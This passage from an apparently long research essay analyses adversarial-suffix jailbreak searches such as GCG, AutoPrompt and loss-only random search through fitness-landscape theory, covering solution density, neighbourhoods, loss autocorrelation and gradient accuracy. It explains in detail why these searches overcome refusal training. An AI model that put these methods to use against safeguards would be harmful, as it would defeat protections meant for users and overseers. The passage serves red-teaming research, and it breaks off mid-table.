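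For refusals, the closest figures are the 6% and 8% success rates that Ciosek and colleagues found for random suffixes. As with 3-SAT, very different distributions can produce the same average. A model may be close to complying with a few of the requests, so that almost any suffix works on them, while nearly every suffix fails on the rest. Or a moderate fraction of suffixes may work on each of many requests. Testing a thousand random suffixes on each request would distinguish the two cases.

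*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports much lower densities, measured on models small enough to run billions of times. Wu and Hilton fed about 4.3 billion random inputs to each of three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and recorded how often each token was the most probable next one. They repeated this for eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled English words. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and tested how well other methods could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

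One of these methods adapts GCG to estimate how common successful inputs are. It changes an input one token at a time, using gradients to propose replacements, and so visits inputs that favour the target much more often than random sampling would. To correct for this, a success that the method visits 1,000 times more often than random sampling would counts for only a thousandth. Methods of this kind gave better estimates than methods that extrapolated from the model's typical outputs. But when the search finds no successes, the estimate drops to zero, which Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report often happens for the rarest targets.

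Parulekar and Liu use a different method, called multilevel splitting, which also helps to explain how a search can reach very rare solutions. It divides one small probability into a product of larger ones. Written for a loss, with falling levels $\ell_1 > \ell_2 > \dots > \ell_K$ and no limit at the start ($\ell_0 = \infty$), it says

$$\Pr(\text{loss} \le \ell_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\text{loss} \le \ell_k \mid \text{loss} \le \ell_{k-1}).$$

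If half of the suffixes at each level also reach the next one, the density after 100 levels is 2^-100, but a handful of samples per level is enough to reach the last level (own calculation). Drawing new samples below the current level from scratch would take as long as blind sampling, so the method makes small changes to samples that have already reached that level. The method does not require a high density of successful suffixes, but it works only if small changes tend to keep the loss low, which is the third premise of the landscape account.

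Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal vectors from which the model computes its output, instead of searching over discrete tokens. These vectors can change smoothly, which makes the rare outputs easier to reach. However, the estimate may include vectors that no text would produce, so it does not directly count token strings.

### How much a few tokens can control

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) asked which next tokens a short prompt can force a model to predict. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, made a given token the most probable continuation. They used GCG to find prompts of four or more tokens.

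| Target | Share reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | over 97%, all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | at least 85%, all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from all ranks, likely to unlikely | 46%, Falcon-7b |

The first two results are less surprising because most of their targets were already plausible continuations under the model. In the third, the search could often make very improbable tokens the most probable, sometimes using four tokens or fewer. Among the targets it reached, unlikely ones needed about as many tokens as likely ones. A token's low initial probability is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to force, which matters because refusal training works by making compliant openings improbable.

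These percentages are lower bounds on what is possible. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a condition under which no prompt can work for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. The fixed text contributes to the layer's output, and $k$ free tokens can offset at most an amount proportional to $k$. If the fixed text pushes the output too far from the desired one, no choice of $k$ tokens can correct it. The theorem does not cover a whole model, so it does not yet show that any particular suffix problem is unsolvable.

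Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured control in bits, on the idea that an attacker can force an output when the input they control carries enough more information than the output. Fort took random 40-token texts and used a search to replace tokens at the start, trying the whole vocabulary at each position in turn, to make a 70-million-parameter model continue with random target tokens. To succeed half the time, the search had to control about 12 tokens for a one-token target, 17 for two and 33 for four. Overall, this is about eight input tokens per output token, or eight input bits per output bit. When Fort instead changed the vectors that represent the input tokens, the same model required about 22 input bits per output bit, and models of the same family with up to 2.8 billion parameters required between 15 and 25.

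The ratio depends on the search as well as the model. Fort's search never revised a token after choosing it, so a better search might have needed fewer free tokens. *Claudini* suggests that the ratio can be much lower, at least on a larger model. Its random-target test on Qwen2.5-7B used 15 free tokens for ten target tokens, a ratio of 1.5. The best method that the AI agents designed reached an average loss of 0.12 on the five targets used to develop it. With that average, no single loss can be above about 0.6 (own calculation), so all five are below 0.69, the threshold that guarantees the exact text. Losses were somewhat higher on new targets.

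For random targets, counting also shows how rare successful suffixes are, without any sampling. A model that always picks its most probable token gives one output for each input, so the densities of all possible outputs add up to one. With a vocabulary of about 150,000, there are about 10^52 strings of ten tokens, so their average density is at most about 10^-52. Some strings will have a far higher density, but no more than one in a million can exceed 10^-46. There are still enough 15-token suffixes to allow about 10^26 successful ones per target on average, although a minority of targets could account for most of them (own calculations).

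The search in *Claudini* thus found far rarer solutions than those that guided search often missed in Wu and Hilton's small models. The rarest targets in those models had densities near 10^-9. Density alone therefore cannot predict which searches succeed. The two tests used different models, search methods and computing budgets, so they do not show that rarer solutions are easier to find. Of the AI agents tested, only GPT-5.5 found the known strategy of telling the model to repeat the string, so the other methods probably reached low losses with different suffixes.

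### Does refusal impose only a few constraints?

A 3-SAT formula with many variables and few clauses is easy to satisfy because most of its variables can take either value. Overcoming an aligned model's refusal may be easy for a similar reason. A 20-token suffix has about 299 bits of freedom, and doing so might use only a small part of them. The size of this constraint in bits is $-\log_2$ of the solution density, the fraction of suffixes that succeed. A density of one in 1,000 is a constraint of about 10 bits, and a density of 2^-100 is a constraint of 100 bits.

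The results with random targets make this plausible. Forcing a model to output ten random tokens imposes a constraint of about 170 bits on average (own calculation). Merely getting it to comply should require far fewer bits, since many different replies count as compliance. But in that test the suffix was the whole input, whereas in a jailbreak the harmful request comes before the suffix and pushes the model toward refusing. The difficulty also depends on more than the number of bits, because a single constraint can involve all 20 suffix tokens at once, unlike a 3-SAT clause, which involves only three variables.

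The number of constraints also depends on what counts as success. A compliant opening constrains only the first few tokens of the reply, while a useful answer also constrains the rest. Zhu and colleagues found that many replies failed after the opening. Avoiding refusal could therefore be a weak constraint on the opening even if the full task is heavily constrained. Evidence that refusal depends on a low-dimensional feature inside the model would be consistent with this, but it would not by itself establish how many token strings can change that feature.

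Four experiments could refute the idea that refusal leaves most of the suffix free:

- Replace single tokens in a successful suffix at random. If half of all replacements at each of 20 positions preserved success, and the positions were independent, the density around that suffix would be about 2^-20. If only one replacement in 1,000 did, it would be about 2^-200 (own calculations), and hardly any of the suffix would be free.
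- Compare the successful suffixes from many runs on the same request. If they nearly all had the same tokens in the same positions, the problem would have a large backbone.
- Make the suffix longer. A variable that appears in no clause doubles the number of solutions and leaves the density unchanged. If the density fell steeply with length, the extra tokens would be adding constraints of their own.
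- Estimate the density for the same requests before and after refusal training, using splitting where random sampling finds nothing. A drop of hundreds of bits would mean that refusal constrains nearly the whole suffix.

Nobody appears to have done any of these on a model's refusals. Carlini and colleagues' results are loosely relevant to the third, since ARCA's success rate nearly tripled when it had ten times as many tokens. But that test didn't involve refusals, and the success rate may have risen because the search became easier rather than because successful suffixes were denser.

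The fourth experiment would be most informative if it also recorded search time, because refusal training could remove most successful suffixes and still leave the rest easy to find. Similarly, satisfiable 3-SAT formulas above the threshold have fewer solutions but take less time to solve.

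## Which suffixes count as neighbours

The designer of a search decides which suffixes count as neighbours. That choice affects which suffixes are traps, but not what share of suffixes succeed. The second premise of the landscape account, that each suffix has many neighbours, therefore describes the search as well as the model. The same holds for software configuration. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (Huang, Mao and Li, 2024) collected more than 86 million performance measurements on three software systems. It points out that local optima cannot be identified from the distribution of such measurements alone, because they depend on which configurations are treated as adjacent.

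### One operator, one landscape

An operator is a rule for producing new candidates from existing ones, such as "flip one variable". Jones (1995), in *One Operator, One Landscape*, argued that each operator defines its own landscape, so a search that uses several operators works on several landscapes. Jones also separated the structure of a landscape from the way a search moves on it. For example, GSAT takes the best flip and another search might take a random improving flip, but both search the same landscape.

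The three-variable formula used earlier to illustrate GSAT shows how much the operator matters. Its only solution makes all three variables true. The table compares an operator that flips one variable with another that flips exactly two (own calculation).

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Violated clauses | Better neighbour by one flip? | Better neighbour by two flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 1 | no | no |
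| false | false | true | 2 | yes | yes |
| false | true | false | 1 | no | yes |
| false | true | true | 1 | yes | no |
| true | false | false | 1 | no | yes |
| true | false | true | 1 | yes | no |
| true | true | false | 1 | yes | no |

With single flips, three assignments have no better neighbour. Double flips give two of them a better neighbour, but leave the three assignments that are one flip from the solution without one. A search that can use either operator gets stuck only when all three variables are false. Adding an operator can remove local minima and never creates one, whereas replacing an operator can do both. But adding one also gives the search more neighbours to check.

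### Counting the neighbours of a suffix

GCG replaces one token at a time, so two suffixes are neighbours if they differ in exactly one position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, a suffix has 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 neighbours. An assignment of 100 SAT variables has 100, one per variable flip. At most 20 replacements turn any of the roughly 2^299 suffixes into any other, while a SAT search may need 100 flips to cross a space of 2^100 assignments (own calculations).

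In the main experiments of Zou and colleagues, GCG's 512 evaluations per step covered only about 0.08% of a suffix's neighbours (own calculation).

### If neighbouring scores were unrelated

A useful baseline is a landscape in which every candidate's score is an independent random number. Kauffman and Levin developed a theory of such landscapes in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*, a 1987 article on evolution. In biology the candidates are genetic sequences and higher scores are better, but the argument depends only on the number of neighbours and applies equally to a loss, where lower is better.

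A candidate with *D* neighbours is a local minimum if its score is the lowest of the *D* + 1. Each of these scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability is 1/(*D* + 1). Nowak and Krug (2015) state this for binary strings in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*. The probability would be 1 in 101 for a 100-bit string and 1 in 639,981 for the 20-token suffix. The possible suffixes would still include about 2^280 local minima (own calculation).

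A search would reach a local optimum much sooner than the rarity of local optima suggests, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Suppose the search always moves to a randomly chosen better neighbour, and let *s* be the share of all candidates that beat the current one. *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model* uses ranks of this kind in place of raw scores. After a move, the new share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *s*, so on average it halves. The search stops when *s* reaches about 1/*D*, where *D* is the number of neighbours, since only about one neighbour is then better.

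If each move halved *s*, the walk would last about log₂ *D* steps, or about 19 for the suffix. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, attribute this estimate to a heuristic argument by Kauffman and Levin. They list Macken and Perelson and Flyvbjerg and Lautrup among those who later analysed such walks in more detail. The estimate is somewhat too high because some moves cut *s* by far more than half. On average, each move lowers the natural logarithm of *s* by 1, compared with 0.69 (ln 2) for halving, so the walk lasts about ln *D* steps. This matches Nowak and Krug's result for long binary strings. It gives about 13 steps for the suffix and about 5 for 100 binary variables (own calculations).

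A search that always takes the best neighbour stops even sooner. After its first step, it can improve again only if the best of a new set of neighbours beats the best of the previous set, which happens half the time. A third step requires three sets in the right order, which has a chance of one in six. The average length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … = *e* − 1, or about 1.72 steps, however large the neighbourhood. (About 5% of a suffix's neighbours carry over from one step to the next, which changes this only slightly.)

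Nowak and Krug also derived a formula for how good the end point is. Applied to the suffix, it implies that a best-neighbour walk ends at a candidate that only about one in 1.6 million others would beat. But the walk would score about 1.7 million suffixes on the way, and the same number of random draws would do about as well (own calculations). A large neighbourhood therefore helps only if neighbouring scores are related.

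### How GCG runs compare with the baseline

The length of a GCG run can't be compared directly with these 13 steps, because GCG makes a fixed number of swaps and does not stop at a local minimum. If neighbouring suffixes had unrelated scores, each step would pick the best of 512 new random scores, and the loss would stay around the same level throughout the run. A new lowest loss would appear only about seven times in 500 steps (own calculation).

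Zou and colleagues saw the average loss decline gradually, which is only weak evidence against this baseline. They did not count improving steps, and an average over many runs can decline smoothly even if each run improves only a few times.

The level that the loss reaches is better evidence. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), which used GCG as a baseline, reports that 100 steps usually brought the loss below 0.5. At 512 evaluations per step, a search among unrelated losses would get this result only if roughly one random suffix in 50,000 had a loss that low (own calculation). Random sampling could check that directly. This check is unnecessary for the random ten-token targets in *Claudini*, because successful inputs for them have an average density of at most about 10^-52, and no search would have found them if losses were unrelated. Neighbouring inputs must therefore have related losses,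 at least in the regions that the search visits.

The opposite extreme from the baseline is a loss to which each position contributes separately. Such a loss would have one minimum, and a best-neighbour walk would reach it in at most 20 swaps, one for each position. Counting the steps of such walks on a language model would show how its landscape compares with the two extremes. Each step takes about 640,000 model runs, which is feasible on very small models like those that Wu and Hilton ran billions of times. Nobody appears to have published such a count for the target loss.

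### One position at a time, or all of them

The closest thing to an experiment on neighbourhoods is Zou and colleagues' comparison of GCG, which spreads its tests over all 20 positions at each step, with AutoPrompt, which tests one position per step. They gave both methods the same loss and the same number of free tokens, steps and evaluations per step.

| | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string, Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
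| Exact string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Average loss on the string, Vicuna-7B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average loss on the string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Single request, Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| Single request, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix for many requests, tested on new ones, Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix for many requests, tested on new ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

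The differences on exact strings are far too large to be chance. But the two methods were close on single requests, and even the 11-point gap on Llama-2 could be chance with only 100 requests (own calculation). GCG's advantage was greatest on the harder goals of producing every token of a string and of finding one suffix that worked for many requests on Llama-2.

An invented example shows why this might be so. Suppose that only four of the 20 positions have swaps that lower the loss, and that 5% of the shortlisted swaps at those four do. AutoPrompt would pick a position with no useful swaps in four steps out of five. GCG would test about 100 swaps at the four useful positions in every step, and would fail to find an improvement in less than 1% of steps (own calculation). If every position offered improvements, this advantage would mostly disappear. So the explanation would fit the table if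 demanding goals leave fewer positions with useful swaps. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

The two methods have the same local minima. AutoPrompt can also change any position over many steps, so both methods get stuck at a suffix that no single-token swap improves. In terms of Jones's distinction, they navigate the same landscape differently. However, the model of a landscape in Jones's dissertation, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), includes the probability that an operator makes each move. By that definition the two landscapes differ, because AutoPrompt makes most swaps unavailable at any given step.

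The comparison also doesn't control for how many different swaps each method tests. Both methods used shortlists of 256 tokens per position and 512 evaluations per step. If AutoPrompt drew all its candidates from the shortlist for one position, it tested at most 256 different swaps per step, and the other evaluations were repeats. GCG would have tested about 490 (own calculation). Part of GCG's advantage may therefore come from testing more candidates rather than more positions.

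*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a design that would avoid this problem. The paper is about text retrieval, where the search looks for a passage that a search engine will rank highly. For a budget of *n* candidates and a passage of *m* tokens, it tests the *n*/*m* most promising replacements at each position. Comparing this with testing the *n* most promising replacements at one position would keep the number of different candidates equal and clearly show the trade-off between covering more positions and testing more replacements at each one.

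Later results support GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt, but not a general rule that one-position searches do worse. In *Claudini*, GCG's loss averaged 4.43 across five sets of results and AutoPrompt's averaged 9.24, with GCG doing better in all five. ARCA, which like AutoPrompt works on one position at a time, averaged 7.11 but had a lower loss than GCG in two of the sets. Those two results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that a one-position search can compete with GCG if its other parts are good enough.

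### Changing several tokens at once

If an operator replaces two tokens at once, a 20-token suffix has about 195 billion neighbours (own calculation), far too many to sample blindly. Some may lower the loss even though neither swap does so alone, just as a double flip solved the small formula from assignments where single flips did not help.

To narrow the choice, *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) ranks single swaps by their exact loss, combines the best ones and tests the combinations. This can save steps when the benefits of the swaps roughly add up. The method is unlikely to find a pair of swaps that raise the loss separately but lower it together, because neither would rank highly by itself. The larger neighbourhood therefore mainly speeds up the search rather than helping it escape local minima.

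Changing several tokens at once may also bring only a small gain over GCG once both methods are well tuned. *Claudini* reports an average loss of 3.88 for the variant MC-GCG (apparently short for "multi-coordinate" GCG) and 4.43 for GCG. After automatic tuning, the averages were 3.20 and 3.26.

### Changing the length or rewriting phrases

*FLRT* (2024) lets the search insert, delete and append tokens as well as replace them. A 20-token suffix has about 670,000 neighbours by insertion and at most 20 by deletion (own calculation). These moves change the suffix's length, so a suffix that no replacement can improve may still improve when it gains or loses a token. *FLRT* takes its proposed tokens from a language model, which favours readable text but excludes most of the possible neighbours.

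Other methods use a language model to rewrite the whole attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif classify these separately from discrete search and note that they can produce only what the proposing model would itself write. The model may produce almost any rewrite, but with very unequal probabilities, so there is no definite list of neighbours to count. It may also readily turn one phrase into another yet almost never make the reverse change. The formula 1/(*D* + 1) has no clear meaning here, but a definition of landscapes that includes probabilities, such as Jones's, can still describe this kind of search.

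### Where the free tokens go

Moving the free tokens elsewhere in the prompt changes every candidate's score but not the number of neighbours. Eddoubi and colleagues repeated their five-model test with the tokens placed before the request instead of after it.

| | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral | 71% | 94% |
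| Llama-2 | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 91% |

Neither placement was better throughout. With 100 requests per model, only the difference on Mistral is clearly larger than chance would produce (own calculation).

Eddoubi and colleagues also moved optimized tokens to the other side of the request without optimizing them again. On Vicuna, tokens optimized to go before the request succeeded 83% of the time there, and 99% of the time if success in either position counted. Moving the tokens worked in 16 of the 17 cases that had failed. If a search could make this move in one step, each of those 16 failures would have had a successful neighbour. Some of the gain may come from having a second try.

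In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested every possible insertion point in 50 requests from AdvBench on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tested each point separately, inserting five tokens and running GCG for 100 steps. The end of the request, where a suffix goes, never gave the lowest loss. But the end was compared with every other position, so it would rarely give the lowest loss even if all positions were equally good. With 15 equally good insertion points per request, it would do so in only about three of the 50 requests, and there would be about a 3% chance that it never did (own calculation). The result is fair evidence that the end is not an especially good place for five tokens on this model, but it does not show how much a longer suffix or a longer search would gain from another position.

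### Suffixes that survive re-tokenization

An attacker who sends text cannot choose the tokens directly, because the tokenizer splits the text again on arrival. Suppose a vocabulary contains "lime", "rick" and "limerick". A search might return "lime" followed by "rick", but the tokenizer may encode the combined text as the single token "limerick". The model then receives a sequence that the search never scored.

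GCG therefore discards candidates whose tokens change when it converts them to text and back. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes this check and notes that GCG keeps all the sampled candidates if every one of them fails. The check has little effect on the baseline calculation, since losing half the neighbours would shorten a random improving walk by less than one step (own calculation). Its effect on a real landscape could be larger. The check turns a suffix into a local minimum if it rejects all the better neighbours, and it can remove a route between two valid suffixes by rejecting one in between.

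The discarded sequences can also be searched. *Adversarial Tokenization* keeps the text fixed and searches among different ways of splitting it into tokens, with its own definition of which splits are neighbours. An attacker who can feed tokens straight to the model can therefore search over many tokenizations of a single text, while GCG's search space includes at most one of them.

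## Why a small change in the suffix gives useful information

Suppose a search has to find a secret phrase of four words, each from a list of 100. There are 100 million possible phrases, and each has 396 neighbours that differ from it in one word. If the score counts the correct positions, every wrong guess has a better neighbour, so a search that tests all the neighbours and moves to the best one finishes in at most four steps, or 1,584 evaluations. If the score is only pass or fail, all wrong guesses score the same, and a blind search needs about 50 million guesses on average (own calculations). The phrases and their neighbours are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the information in the score.

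The third premise of the landscape account is that neighbouring suffixes have related target losses, so a search can make progress by comparing them.

### Autocorrelation and correlation length

To measure how closely neighbouring scores are related, researchers take a random walk across the landscape, moving to a random neighbour at each step and recording the score. Autocorrelation is the correlation between scores that are $k$ steps apart. If $d_t$ is the difference between the $t$-th score on a walk of $n$ candidates and the walk's average score, the usual estimate is

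$$\rho(k) = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{n-k} d_n}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}.$$

An autocorrelation near 1 means that $k$ steps hardly change the score, and one near 0 means that the new score is nearly uncorrelated with the starting score. On many landscapes the autocorrelation falls roughly as $e^{-k/\tau}$, where $\tau = -1/\ln \rho(1)$ is the correlation length. A short correlation length means a rugged landscape.

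Scoring guesses at the secret phrase by the number of correct positions gives a $\rho(1)$ of about 0.75 and a correlation length of about 3.4 steps, while pass-or-fail scoring gives a $\rho(1)$ of almost zero. A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables has a $\rho(1)$ of about 0.97 and a correlation length of about 29 steps, regardless of the number of clauses (own calculations). Yet formulas with few clauses are easy to solve and those near the satisfiability threshold are hard, so a long correlation length does not guarantee an easy search.

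Autocorrelation can still be informative when each score takes a lot of computation. Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, applied it to a search over neural network designs, where scoring one candidate means training a network. Their walks had only 30 steps, and each step moved to the best of three random neighbours to stay closer to the regions a real search would visit. On a task of recognizing handwritten digits, changes to layer settings or learning settings gave mostly high autocorrelation, and nearly all the searches went well. Changes to the network's structure gave lower autocorrelation and more erratic searches. Rodrigues and colleagues counted values above 0.15 as smooth, but this threshold is a rule of thumb that Jones had suggested for a different measure.

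### The NK model

Kauffman's NK model is a family of artificial landscapes that range from smooth to rugged. A candidate has $N$ positions, and each position contributes an amount that depends on its own value and the values at $K$ other positions. These amounts are random numbers, one for each combination of those $K+1$ values, and the score is the average of the $N$ contributions. Changing one position replaces $K+1$ of the contributions on average, so $\rho(1) = 1 - (K+1)/N$.

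With $K = 0$, a search can choose the best token for each position separately, and there is only one minimum. With $K = N-1$, every change replaces every contribution, so scores are unrelated, as in the previous section's baseline. For values of $K$ in between, the table gives the expected number of better neighbours of a candidate that only one in 3.5 million others would beat. These are our own calculations for 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, with normally distributed contributions.

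| *K* | *ρ*(1) | Correlation length in steps | Better neighbours out of 639,980 | Better neighbours in a random sample of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 19.5 | 135,000 | 108 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 19,000 | 15 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

Even in a quite rugged landscape, with a correlation of 0.5, this very good candidate has more than a thousand better neighbours, and a random sample of 512 neighbours contains one of them on average. A moderate correlation is therefore enough for token search, because the neighbourhood is so large.

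A language model's output can depend on all 20 suffix tokens and still change only slightly when one of them changes. So the model need not be at the rugged end, even though every part of the target loss depends on every suffix token. The NK model puts that much dependence at the rugged end because it assumes that a contribution changes completely when any of its inputs changes.

### Fitness-distance correlation

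Even when similar candidates have related scores, those scores don't necessarily lead to a solution. Jones helped to develop fitness-distance correlation as a measure of difficulty. It is the correlation between a candidate's score, or "fitness", and the number of single changes separating it from the nearest solution. Where lower scores are better, a value near 1 means that scores improve steadily on the way to a solution, and a value near −1 means that improving scores lead away from it.

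The measure can be wrong in both directions. For example, four-word phrases could be scored by their number of wrong words, except that every phrase with exactly one wrong word gets the worst score, 4. This exception changes only 396 of 100 million scores, and the correlation stays above 0.999. But a search that accepts only improvements will almost always get stuck at two wrong words, because correcting either one now gives the worst score (own calculation).

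The opposite error can occur with strings of 100 zeros and ones where the only solution is all ones. If the score is the number of ones and lower is better, the scores lead away from the solution to the string of all zeros. A path back can be added by giving the strings 1000…, 1100…, 1110… and so on scores of −1, −2, −3, down to −100 for the solution. A random sample will almost never include a string on this path, so the measured correlation is −1. But a best-neighbour search reaches the path and follows it to the solution in fewer than 200 steps (own calculation).

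Less artificial landscapes can also be misleading. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) reports a fitness-distance correlation of −0.03 and an autocorrelation of 0.12 for one NK landscape, both of which suggest a hard problem. But the best candidate's accessibility was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. When half of the candidates were missing from the data, the measured autocorrelation fell to 0.06 and the accessibility to 0.32, so incomplete data can make a landscape look harder than it is.

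A random sample of suffixes would be almost useless. Only about one random suffix in 1,600 matches a given successful 20-token suffix in any position (own calculation), so nearly all the distances from it would be 20. A better test would start from a successful suffix, replace one, two, three or more of its tokens at random, and record how fast the loss rises. This would still measure the distance to only one known solution, and a closer one might exist.

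### Partial progress in the target loss

The target loss can fall long before the reply changes. Suppose a model always picks its most probable token and refuses to write limericks. It gives the first target token, "Here", a probability of one in 100,000 and gives "Sorry" nearly all the rest. A swap that makes "Here" ten times as likely lowers the loss by ln 10, or about 2.3. Four such swaps would raise the probability to one in ten and lower the loss by 9.2 in total, but the reply would still begin with "Sorry" (own calculation, with invented figures). Someone who saw only the replies would count every swap as a failure, which is why hiding a model's probabilities can serve as a defence.

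The loss also falls when later target tokens become more likely, even if the model would not yet write the earlier ones. The calculation scores each target token as if the model had already written the preceding ones, a method that Ciosek and colleagues call teacher forcing. A swap that makes "limerick" more likely after "Here is a" therefore lowers the loss even if the model would still almost certainly refuse at the first word.

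This information is available because the model's probabilities can change by small amounts, not because the score uses a logarithm. A search that compares suffixes for a single request would make the same choices if it used the probability of the whole phrase instead of its logarithm, because both scores rank all suffixes in the same order.

However, a finely graded score does not by itself make a small change informative. In the NK model with $K = N-1$, scores can take any value, but neighbouring scores are unrelated. The random-target results in *Claudini* imply that neighbouring suffixes have related losses, but do not show how closely related.

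### Measurements on prompts

Nobody appears to have published an autocorrelation or a correlation length for the target loss. Measuring either would take little compute, since a random walk of 1,000 swaps needs about as many model runs as two steps of GCG. But a walk among random suffixes would describe only typical parts of the landscape, which a search soon leaves. Walks that favour better neighbours, like those of Rodrigues and colleagues, would better represent the parts a search passes through.

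The closest measurements are for ordinary instructions rather than adversarial suffixes. *SAGE* collected between 58 and 96 prompts for each of three tasks from its own optimization runs. It represented each prompt as a vector, with similar meanings close together, and measured how quickly differences in accuracy grew with distance. The fitted curve implies that the accuracies of two prompts at distance $d$ have a correlation of $\rho(d) = e^{-d/a}$, where $a$ is the correlation length.

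| Task | *a* | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating everyday apps | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The relation extended almost four times as far on the labelling task as on the other two. The two more rugged tasks had nearly equal values of $a$, but different search methods did best on them, so ruggedness alone did not determine which method was best.

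These results are only related evidence for token search, because distance is measured by meaning and the score is task accuracy. Closeness in meaning may predict the loss poorly for mostly meaningless suffixes. The fitted curve also cannot produce a negative correlation and does not account for measurement noise.

### How accurate the gradient is

GCG's shortlists are only as good as the gradient's predictions. The model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers. If $E_u$ is the embedding of the current token and $E_v$ that of a replacement, the estimated effect of the swap is

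$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (E_v - E_u)^\top \nabla \mathcal{L},$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. This treats the loss as a straight slope, although it may curve between one embedding and the other.

An example with one-number embeddings shows how badly this can fail. Let the loss be $(e-3)^2$ and the current token have $e = 0$, so the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. Three possible replacements have embeddings 1, 3 and 10. The formula predicts that they will change the loss by −6, −18 and −60, but the real changes are −5, −9 and +40, so the replacement predicted to lower the loss most is the only one that raises it.

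With longer embeddings, direction matters as well. *TAO-Attack* (2026) notes that the formula combines a jump's length with how well it lines up with the downhill direction. A long jump in a poor direction can therefore outrank a shorter one in a better direction.

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well predicted and actual effects agreed among the tokens on GCG's shortlists. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), they found 0.044, which rose to 0.285 when they added a penalty for distant embeddings. The first figure may understate the gradient's accuracy, because it covers only tokens that the gradient had already selected. Similarly, an entrance exam that predicts success in a school can look useless among the admitted pupils, because they all scored high.

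*ADAPT* supports this reading with a harmless task, finding text that activates a chosen feature inside Gemma-2-2B. The researchers revisited the steps of earlier GCG runs, tried new single-token swaps and recorded which ones raised the activation. Within the gradient's shortlist, high- and low-ranked tokens raised it almost equally often, although the top-ranked ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When replacements came from the whole vocabulary, higher-ranked tokens raised the activation more often. The gradient thus seems better at separating promising tokens from the rest than at ordering the promising ones. It also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

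In tests by Li and colleagues on Llama-2, sampling more often from the top of GCG's own ranking left the average final loss almost unchanged, at 0.347 compared with 0.350 for standard GCG. When the ranking included the distance penalty, the same change lowered the loss from 0.309 to 0.268. Standard GCG reached 0.247 by testing eight times as many swaps per step, so more testing can make up for a poor ranking.

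### Searching without gradients

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. A search could test random swaps instead. This wouldn't change the loss of any suffix, but the search might need many more tests. As an invented example, if one in 50 shortlisted swaps lowered the loss and only one in 1,000 random swaps did, the random search would need on average 20 times as many tests to find an improvement.

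Fort's token search used neither gradients nor a hand-written prompt, which shows that the loss alone can be enough to guide the search. Trying the whole vocabulary at each of 12 positions was enough to force one target token half the time. This took roughly 600,000 model runs if the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (own calculation), which was practical because the model was very small.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used a loss-only search on much larger models. The search changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if a chosen first word of the reply became more likely. The paper reported that with this method, GPT-4 judged the attack successful on all 50 test requests for several models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3.

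However, the search was only part of the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote a detailed prompt that pushed the model toward compliance, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo this prompt succeeded every time without search. On the Llama models, the key was to start the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The prompt also specified how the rest of the reply should go, which may explain why the probability of a single word was enough to guide the search. The results show that gradients are unnecessary when the search starts close enough to success, but they don't show how much gradients help from an arbitrary starting point.

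Ciosek and colleagues tested how exact the gradient needs to be. They ran GCG on training requests, recorded the model's internal state and the true gradient at each step, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the internal state. On new requests, they replaced the computed gradient with the formula's prediction and kept the rest of the search the same.

| | Computed gradient | Predicted gradient |
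|---|---|---|
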